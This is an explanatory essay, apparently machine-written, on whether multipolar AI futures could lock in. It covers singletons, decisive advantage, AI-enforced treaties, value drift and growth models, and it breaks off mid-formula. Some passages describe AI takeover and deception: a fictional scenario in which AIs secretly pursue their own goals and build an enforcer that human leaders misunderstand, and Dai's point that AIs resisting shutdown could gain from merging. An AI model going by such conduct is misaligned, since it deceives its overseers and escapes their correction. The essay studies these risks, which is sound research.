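# Multipolar AI Futures and Lock-in: Whether Long-run Outcomes Can Become Fixed When Several Powers Race for Resources

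## What a multipolar AI future is, and what it would mean to lock one in

A multipolar AI future is one in which several states, companies or AI systems hold great AI-enabled power, and none of them, alone or in a firm alliance, can impose its will on all the others. They compete for capital, energy, territory and compute (the chips and data centres that run AI, or the amount of calculation they supply). Writers on the long-run future ask whether such a competition could end in lock-in, an arrangement that then lasts for a very long time. People usually picture lock-in as one state or machine taking control of the world and keeping it. It is less obvious whether a world of rivals could become permanently fixed, because rivalry has been one of the causes of historical change.

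Most of this literature assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Some of it assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields.

### Polarity and the singleton

The term "multipolar" comes from international relations, where polarity means the number of great powers in the system. The Hoover Institution describes a multipolar system as one in which several roughly equal great powers form alliances and check one another. A bipolar system has two superpowers and a unipolar system has one. Queen Mary University of London describes the world as multipolar from the eighteenth century until 1945, bipolar until the Soviet Union fell, and unipolar after 1990. Some scholars use "multipolar" only for more than two centres of power, while others, the EA Forum notes, apply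 it to anything that is not unipolar. Writing on AI tends to use the broader meaning. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, so a contest between the United States and China alone would count.

The meaning of "unipolar" differs more sharply between the two fields. The United States of the 1990s had no equal in a major war, but it could not levy taxes in China or stop China from growing. Writers on AI usually mean something much stronger. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, for instance, call an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes the future.

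Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls this stronger condition a singleton. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton may contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as how to avoid an arms race.

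Bostrom extends the concept of a singleton to cover a world whose advanced cultures have all come to accept the same values. That is awkward for questions about rivalry, because three armed powers that shared those values could then count as a singleton. It is clearer to keep the word for an actual authority at the top, whether a state, an alliance, a world government or an AI. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. The economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the most vocal in disagreeing, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

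In a hypothetical world, three powers, A, B and C, hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the world's compute and the same shares of its economic output. None has a majority, but any two together do. B and C can outweigh A with a combined 55 percent as long as they cooperate. If A and B formed a firm alliance, they would hold 80 percent, and the world might stop being multipolar even though all three powers still existed.

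Polarity is therefore a matter of degree. A world split 45–35–20 is more multipolar than one split 80–15–5, and no particular share marks the boundary. Shares of output are an imperfect measure of who can resist whom. If C makes a component that every chip factory needs, its 20 percent share understates its leverage.

Polarity can differ between levels, too. A, B and C may be rivals abroad while a single ruler controls everything inside A. Or a dozen AI companies may compete for customers inside A, so that power is dispersed at home as well. Polarity also depends on which actors one counts. If three rival governments all relied on copies of one AI system, the world would be multipolar when counted by states but close to unipolar when counted by AIs.

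### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's 2014 book also supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would end multipolarity. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

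An actor can have a decisive advantage without using it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches how the first project to build AGI might pull so far ahead that it could disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or shut other actors out of space. The project could then choose to hand power back. Rivals might also act before the lead became decisive. They could force the leader to share the AI itself by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

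How large must a head start be? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model with two AIs. The leader needs an attack time *AT* to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower the follower. The follower needs a defence time *DT* to prepare, and it began its development later by a lag *LT*. The leader ends up alone if

*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. A follower that lags by 15 days is ready on day 25 and survives, but one that lags by 25 days is not ready until day 35, which is too late. The time each AI needs to reach the capacity to fight doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that a completed defence always works and that the two sides cannot bargain. The second assumption is a large one, because a leader able to attack might still prefer a deal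 if bargaining were possible.

### What counts as lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in in terms of an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. How that feature will turn out is notably uncertain before the event and much less so afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones that would be assigned by a hypothetical, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as chance.

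In the three-power example, such an observer might at first give A a 30 percent chance of ending up with everything, B 15 percent and C 5 percent, and spread the remaining 50 percent over all the ways of dividing the world. If an event such as a treaty or an invention then leads the observer to put 95 percent on a lasting division close to 45–35–20, that event has locked in the shares.

Lock-in does not require a single world ruler. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives an example in which independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently infeasible and multipolarity itself is locked in. A lock-in of values that eventually ends can still count, but only if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is, so a fifty-year stalemate between A, B and C would be far too short.

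An older usage emphasises the impossibility of escape. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes a definition from the same book, on which lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This leaves open for whom change must be impossible. Suppose A's founders staff its government with AI officials who prefer the constitution exactly as it stands. The officials have the authority to amend it but never will. Ord's wording requires a decision about whether that makes change impossible, while the test of uncertainty requires only that an amendment has become very improbable.

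Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their test does not distinguish a rash decision to make somebody's first guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. Lock-in is also not bad by definition. People might want to entrench basic human rights, and some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from locking in later.

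In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill accepts this definition as the best available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that cannot be left, whereas in many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could leave it but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that is likely to persist does not work either, because a strict reading excludes a society that can never escape a cycle of boom and bust. Some events also matter greatly without preserving any state. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, that would change what to expect of the distant future, even if the American system of government later changed beyond recognition.

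MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future even in the very long run. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of path dependence, with no sharp threshold. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it shows that one can hold a moderate form of the thesis, in which much of the future may be settled soon while most of it remains open.

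### Power, shares and values

A claim that "the outcome" will lock in is hard to assess without knowing which feature of the outcome is meant. The definition of lock-in on the blog Cold Takes covers both who is in power and which religions or ideologies dominate. In a world of several powers, the division of resources is a third feature, and one of these features can lock in while the others keep changing.

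Shares could stay at 45–35–20 for a million years while elections inside each power kept changing its goals. A dynasty could rule A forever but adopt a new creed every century. Shares could also keep shifting among powers whose values never changed. MacAskill regards the persistence of values as much more important than the survival of any particular ruler or regime. This seems reasonable, since a change of ruler makes little difference to the far future if every possible ruler wants the same things.

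*AGI and Lock-in* defines value lock-in by comparing the values powerful actors could hold before and after it. Beforehand, they might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The smaller set can have more than one member, so values can be locked in even while powers disagree. For example, the world would meet the definition if A became permanently liberal, B permanently nationalist and C permanently theocratic.

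### Why compute, energy and capital

After AGI, a country could in effect manufacture workers, which no country can do today. It could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, and then spend what they produce on more chips and robots. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* centres its argument on this loop. Compute comes first on the list because chips running AGI amount to a labour force that their owner can enlarge by investing.

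But AI labour needs factories, machines and raw materials to produce physical goods. The world's stock of productive physical capital is worth roughly $400 trillion and is spread over many countries, so a company with a monopoly on the best AI would still own very little of it. Energy limits both AI labour and physical production, since data centres and factories run on it. Territory provides sites for them, along with materials and power. This eventually includes territory beyond Earth, where nearly all of the sun's output goes unused.

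Ownership would also determine who earns income. Bostrom's book assumes, among other things, cheap substitutes for human workers, light regulation and secure property rights. Under these assumptions, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, and all the income goes to capital, which includes AI. *Superintelligence 17* contrasts this with the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to keep complementing human work. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, a lead in compute would still be worth having but would compound far less.

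Fear of falling behind militarily adds to the economic motive. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the competition for superintelligence, traces the race to the assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it, and that states understand this and act rationally. If A and B each believe in this advantage, that is enough to start the race, even if they are wrong.

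### Four ways a race could end in a fixed outcome

- One competitor wins: A's lead grows until B and C can no longer resist, and A becomes a singleton.
- The powers bind themselves by agreement: A, B and C sign a treaty and give AI systems the task of enforcing it, which could make it last far longer than any treaty that depends on human officials.
- Each power holds its share because attack does not pay: seizing territory or resources costs so much more than defending them (a condition called defence dominance) that the division stays where it was when fighting became pointless.
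- Competition continues and selects the same kind of outcome whoever takes part: powers that put everything into growth displace those that spend on anything else, so the survivors resemble one another whichever of them they are.

The routes to lock-in fix different things. Victory settles who holds power, but the winner still has to choose its values and might reflect for a long time first. A treaty can fix whatever its signatories write into it. Defence dominance preserves each power's share of resources, though each may keep changing within its own borders. Under selection, shares can keep shifting while the range of values that can survive narrows.

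Lock-in by agreement is also a borderline case of a multipolar future. If the AI systems that enforce the treaty can overrule all three signatories on every important question, A, B and C have created a singleton by consent. If the treaty covers only a few matters, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leaves the rest to the signatories, the world remains multipolar and only those matters are fixed.

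## Conceptual arguments: how several powers could fix the future without one of them winning

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman and published by Forethought, gives the most detailed argument that lock-in is possible. The last step of the argument assumes that one institution already dominates the world, or that most of the world's powers agree to create one. A multipolar future has no dominant institution, so the argument's relevance to it depends largely on how much of the argument holds without one.

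### The feasibility argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They think AI of roughly human ability would be enough. They do not claim that this becomes possible as soon as somebody invents AGI, because sufficiently stable AI might take longer to develop.

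Such an institution needs a lasting record of its purpose, and written texts are poor records. The Bible's writers, for example, recorded too few of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. An AI system that had studied the opinions of the institution's founders in detail could answer such questions, and so could a digital emulation of a founder's brain.

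The institution can also copy digital records exactly. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of corruption over some period. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of error falls to about 3 in 10,000, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100,000. The institution can then repair the bad copies and repeat the process. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre damages every copy inside it. The institution would therefore spread its copies over distant sites, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

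It is easier to preserve a goal than to find officials who will keep pursuing it. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they die. AI officials might have neither problem, but they would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. Humans seem to store their values across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems do the same, a new experience could occasionally shift their values, even if the hardware never made an error.

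Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions against this drift:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up the original AI system, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a verdict.
- It briefs several copies with the same evidence in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong.
- It often resets AI workers to a state that it has already tested.
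- Where a job needs long experience, less experienced copies supervise the worker and can block a dangerous action.

A cautious institution could keep its AI systems from encountering any argument that would reliably corrupt them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

Behavioural tests can miss an AI system that behaves badly only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody knows how to factorise. To detect such a system, inspectors would have to read its intentions from its internal computations. The three authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build AI transparent enough for this, if it chose its designs partly for that purpose and made large sacrifices.

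The remaining step is to stop anyone from overthrowing the dominant institution. It could make loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and could even assign one to watch each person. In 2022, it cost ten dollars an hour to rent eight chips with a combined speed probably similar to or greater than a human brain's, so watching everyone would take only a small part of a rich economy's output. Less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution mainly has to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach.

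Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the storage and suppression steps solid and are less sure about loyal staff. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate completely if it had to. They put the probability that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible at 20 percent or more.

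### What is left when nobody dominates

In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of MacAskill's paper, a reader objects that competition among several undying institutions with conflicting values might restart natural selection. The future would then be no more settled than the course of evolution.

This objection applies only weakly to storage, because B can keep copies of its constitution under mountains and in orbit whether or not A exists. A rival does increase the risk of deliberate attack, since it might be able to find and destroy every copy.

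Keeping AI staff loyal is harder for a power with rivals. In the feasibility argument, alignment is a relatively simple problem partly because a dominant institution could ban unaligned AI. Its own AI would then face no competition, so it could use slow and wasteful methods of checking. A power with rivals falls behind if checking slows its growth. Suppose A and B start with equal output, but A spends so much on testing and resetting its AI that it grows by 8 percent a year while B grows by 10. After fifty years, A has only 40 percent of B's output. A also cannot safely halt its technological progress while B continues.

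Suppression works only inside a power's own borders. Power A can watch its citizens, but it already has a rival of similar strength, power B, which a dominant institution would have prevented from emerging. Without an agreement, A also has no right to inspect B's weapons laboratories or stop B's spacecraft.

The argument therefore applies only in part to a world of rivals. Such a world could still become fixed if each power were secure at home and able to keep its international position, if the powers bound themselves to a treaty they could not break, or if nothing were left to cause values to change.

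### Lock-in inside one country

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a world power could make a constitution permanent, and notes that a single country could do something similar within its borders. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and would give the AI the power to do so, perhaps by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AI in disputed cases. It would keep copies of the AI in several places, and officials would periodically reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

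AI would also free rulers from needing other people to carry out their orders, a need that has traditionally limited their power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish revolts that a regime's essential supporters start or permit from revolts that succeed despite those supporters' resistance. If loyal AI systems ran the army and police, no defection by human supporters could bring the regime down. If the regime also had vastly more force than the population, a popular uprising would fail too.

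The same change could also make it easier to seize power. A general who plans a coup today has to win over other officers, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. A small group that secretly controlled the goals of an automated army would have far fewer people to persuade. It would need access to the AI's training or its chain of command. The safeguards that protect a legitimate government from revolt would then protect the group.

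MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind or train a close imitation of it. His copies could then fill the Politburo, the police and the army, and nobody inside the system would want to change it. Such a regime would not need terror or surveillance if its subjects were designed to love their ruler. Most new beings after AGI will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents or governments might one day choose the preferences of human children too.

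The methods that could protect a dictatorship could also protect elections. A country's AI systems could prevent coups while still allowing voters to change the government and the law. The electoral procedure would last, but the country's values may keep changing.

None of this protects a regime from foreign powers. MacAskill therefore adds that lock-in at home becomes indefinite only if the country goes on to dominate the world or can stably retain a share of global power. In the three-power example, C might have a perfectly stable government while its share of world output falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. C would then survive only as long as A and B let it. Defence dominance, especially in space, or a treaty could prevent that.

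### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Ordinary treaties between rivals suffer from a commitment problem. Suppose B is growing faster than A and will overtake it in ten years. B promises never to use its future strength against A. The promise may be sincere, but both sides know B will have less reason to keep it once B is stronger. A may therefore prefer to fight now, although both would be better off under a deal they could trust.

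AI might allow them to make such a deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that powers with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise, and give them enough military force to do it. B's promise would then no longer depend on what B wants in ten years. The systems would enforce the deal against B even when B was the strongest of the three, provided B could neither retrain them nor build an army outside their control.

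Wei Dai explored a more radical version years earlier. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and each choice has costs. Trade requires bargaining and the enforcement of contracts, while a merged company has more trouble making its managers and employees serve its owners. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggests that AIs may find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI to act for both. In the simplest form, the new AI would choose whatever outcome gives the highest value of

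0.6 × *U*<sub>A</sub> + 0.4 × *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how good the outcome is by the goals of A's AI and B's AI. The weights come from bargaining. Once the new AI controls everything, they stay as they are, so a temporary advantage at the time of the merger becomes a permanent one.

In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it may be unable to merge with one that does not, because the other AI could not rely on the merged goals lasting. If merging brings large gains, countries that keep their AI under human control could lose out on them. But current AI systems cannot merge this way, and the ability might arrive gradually.

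Any such treaty requires a great deal of verification. MacAskill writes that both countries would need a verifiable agreement that all their military and police AIs and robots are aligned with the treaty. A has to know that the enforcing AI has the goals B says it has, that no hidden instruction will make it side with B in a crisis, and that B has no secret factory making robots loyal to B alone. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from the numbers that make up its neural network.

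*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, illustrates how much new technology several powers might need to lock in a division of resources. Three AIs come close to war in 2027. Elara-3 serves the United States, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 secretly pursue their own goals. The three agree to give Deep-2 50 percent of space and the others 25 percent each, and they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories spend almost a year making new chips that can run nothing else.

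Until then, the parties use cruder methods that inspectors can check by eye. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips, while intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres. Most governments believe Consensus-1 only enforces a treaty on AI development. The AIs can trust it because they built it, but many human leaders cannot understand it and find out too late that it serves a broader bargain.

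The scenario is an illustration and carries little weight as a forecast. Its author tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and ran into various problems with them, but admits this might reflect a lack of imagination. The ending still exposes a gap in the simple case for AI-enforced treaties. Two AIs may be able to verify a commitment that the people they represent cannot understand, and a deal between rival states could then lock in the AIs' preferences instead of the states' own.

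The story also ends with a US-led world government, so its bargain preserves several powers in space but not on Earth.

Treaty proposals are more modest and focus on computing power, which is easier to count than goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim is to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

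Even this is difficult to inspect. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure uranium enrichment, which must be much higher for weapons than for power stations. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that computations leave no such physical trace, so a visitor to a data centre cannot easily tell what its chips have been doing. Aaron Scher acknowledges the same problem in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* lists the collapse of the initial treaty and harder-than-expected verification research among the ways the 2040 plan could fail.

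An AI-enforced treaty would need all this and also a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals, which nobody has yet. The powers could avoid part of the problem by building the AI together from the start. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Each side could then watch the system being built, but would still have to make sure that the other had no second laboratory.

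Diplomacy is far from producing any of these schemes. Before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress warned against expecting the meeting to produce a treaty. It recommended that the two sides share their concerns about losing control of AI models.

### Values that settle by default

Lock-in might also happen without a treaty or a deliberate plan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values could stabilise on their own if four conditions were all true at once, a combination they call "not very unlikely".

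One condition that could help fix the future without a single winner is technological maturity, the point at which nearly all possible important technologies exist. New inventions have often changed which values succeed. Agriculture, for example, probably favoured societies that accepted hierarchy. After technological maturity, there would be no more shocks of this kind. Another condition is that people stop dying of old age, which would slow the change that comes from one generation replacing another.

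The other two conditions concern AI. People must be able to align AI with any goal, stably and with few resources, so that no faction loses its values when it hands work over to machines. AI systems must also be equally good at gaining wealth and power whatever their final goals are. If an AI that serves a monastery can run a mine or an army as well as one that serves a conqueror, the monastery does not have to give up its values to compete.

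This argument suits a multipolar world better than the others do, because it needs neither a dominant institution nor an agreement. People change their minds as they age, so long lives alone would not keep values fixed. MacAskill points to technology that may one day let people edit their own beliefs and preferences, which might prevent such changes. A religious believer could choose to make doubt impossible, and social pressure might push others to do the same to protect views their community considers essential.

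The weakest condition is probably that AIs compete equally well whatever their goals. However capable its AI is, a power that wants to spend half its income on art has less left for growth than one that wants only to grow. Over time, this difference might select for the values of powers that put growth first. All four conditions also have to hold at the same time. If each had a 60 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only 13 percent. They may well be correlated, since advanced AI could help bring about each of them, so the calculation only illustrates how four conditions can each be plausible but implausible together.

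### Lock-in escape velocity

A power could make its rule permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in office for 10 years. During that time they develop the means to stay for another 20, and during those 20 they find a way to stay for 40 more. If each period lets them secure a longer one, they have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The outcome may therefore become fixed long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

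For this to work, the chance of failure has to shrink quickly enough from one period to the next. If the periods keep doubling, the leaders need 17 of them to pass a million years. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, they have about a 17 percent chance of surviving all 17. But if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, their chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81 percent. The phrase "very probably" in the original example could describe either case.

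MacAskill's example assumes a single world government, and a regime with rivals is less likely to last. A may remove nearly every threat at home, but it does not control the threat from B and C. If foreign powers have a constant 1 percent chance per decade of overthrowing A's regime, the regime has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Rivals could still reach escape velocity together. A ten-year truce might give them time to develop better inspections, which would support a twenty-year treaty, and so on. The AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenario do something similar when they replace severed cables with specialised chips.

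These are arguments that lock-in could happen, and they give only indirect evidence about whether it will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that their concern is feasibility, but they offer one general reason to expect some stability eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one at some point. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the society remains unsettled after 5,000 years is less than 1 percent. The chance need not stay fixed, but Finnveden et al. answer that if every such state became permanently unlikely, that would itself suggest that something about society had already stabilised.

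MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century does concern likelihood. It rests partly on the belief that AI will soon advance very fast. In the paper's summary, MacAskill gives a probability of more than one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. The estimate also covers every route to lasting influence, and MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, so the figure is not the probability that several rival powers will lock in a division of the world.

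### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson doubts that immortal AI would do as much as these arguments require. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, objects that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. Bacteria, which biologists until recently thought immortal, still compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change. Software does not age, but it "consistently rots". Hanson concludes that MacAskill's case depends on one AI rapidly outgrowing everybody else, which Hanson considers unlikely.

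Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite this response without answering it point by point, but their precautions against drift partly answer the objection about values. Unlike a firm, an AI institution could bring back its founder in the original state of mind to review this year's decisions. It could also reload old software and, if it dominated the world, stop its surroundings from changing so much that the software no longer worked. No power has that last option in a multipolar world. A power whose rivals keep inventing things has to keep updating its AI, and each update could introduce drift. Hanson's comparison with firms is therefore strongest for competing powers, unless they agree to slow down together or reach technological maturity.

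The objection about takeover is weaker here, because a treaty or a stable division of power does not require one AI to outgrow the rest. Hanson himself finds a decentralised world of competing immortals easy to imagine. He also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that aliens could end a lock-in, but they count anything that lasts for millions of years as lock-in. Competition from aliens would therefore limit how long a lock-in could last without ruling one out.

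In his book, MacAskill hopes for a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, and wants institutions strong enough to restrain competition in the meantime. Hanson's most serious worry is that such institutions might themselves cause lock-in, and much sooner than competition would. An AI able to hold A, B and C to a treaty would have this kind of power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that institutions could still allow change, but only through approved procedures, which here might mean a vote by all three signatories. But if each signatory has a veto, the power that gains most from the original terms can block any amendment. If two can outvote the third, A has to worry from the start that B and C will combine to rewrite the treaty against it.

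## Growth models: whether an early lead shrinks or grows into dominance

Robin Hanson thinks it unlikely that one AI will rapidly outgrow everybody else. Tom Davidson takes the possibility more seriously in Forethought's 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He argues that a country that produced 99 percent of world output might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and leaves out military responses from rivals.

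### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same constant percentage rate, an economy eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson argues that AGI would probably make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises over time, because output can be invested in chips and robots that produce more output.

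The simplest version of the argument has no trade between countries and no copying. Each country's output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the strength of the feedback. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is always *k* times its current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

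| Period | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger country's output becomes infinite in period 50, so the formula must fail before then. The smaller country's output reaches 2 in that period. It follows the larger country's path with a constant delay of 50 periods. The ratio of their outputs grows without limit because the same 50-period lead covers more and more growth.

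An early lead can turn into dominance even without infinite growth. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent bigger and both countries grow by 3 percent a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output. Davidson thinks that AI labour and physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks.

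### Why the leader needs more than half

Trade changes this result, because countries that trade with one another grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries, which produce the remaining 75 percent, could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest and still safely outgrow them.

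Davidson considers it plausible that the United States would pass this threshold after developing AGI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold with the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would lift the American share to about 70 percent. But Britain's rise, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, took four centuries and never brought it near half. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when a group of industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. That precedent supports the idea of a leading group better than that of a single winner.

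A bloc of countries starts closer to dominance than a single country does. The United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce 50.5 percent of world output, according to Davidson's figures, so the bloc would lose its majority if even one of them left.

In the three-power example with a 45–35–20 split, any two powers that trade with each other can outgrow the third, and no power can outgrow the other two. But a bloc with a narrow majority pulls ahead slowly at first. If B and C start with a combined output of 55 against A's 45, and *k* is 0.0001, the ratio of their output to A's rises only from 1.2 to 1.5 in the first 100 periods, although it reaches 23 by period 180. A would have plenty of time to offer C a better deal.

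No country makes everything it needs, either. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and the United States would need a long time to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson replies that a leader could accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two thirds, a country with 60 percent of the world's output would still have 60 percent, and once output was doubling every year or faster, growth would soon make up for the fall. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

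This reply assumes that the split hurts both sides equally. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else's fell to half, the leader's share would drop from 60 percent to 50, and it would lose its majority. The outcome depends on who controls the parts that are hardest to replace.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technology diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can buy, copy or steal technologies that the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technologies. Likewise, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computation, made similar systems easier to build.

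A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to block profitable exports, keep out spies and hackers, and somehow prevent foreigners from taking apart its robots and chips. Its companies would resist, because they would earn more by selling abroad. The policy would make the country poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of the future world economy.

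Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, because AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in an existing German factory. If several American companies competed to provide this service, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

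Copying might still be too slow. If AI let the leader make progress at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. If human engineers needed months to understand a new machine, it would be obsolete by the time they could copy it. This matters most if only the leader has such AI. If followers can rent it or build something nearly as good, they can copy faster too.

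A leader–follower model by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes the effect of copying more exact. The leader's AI capability advances at speed *ν*, the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month. If all three stay constant, the gap settles at

(*ν* − *a*) / *δ*.

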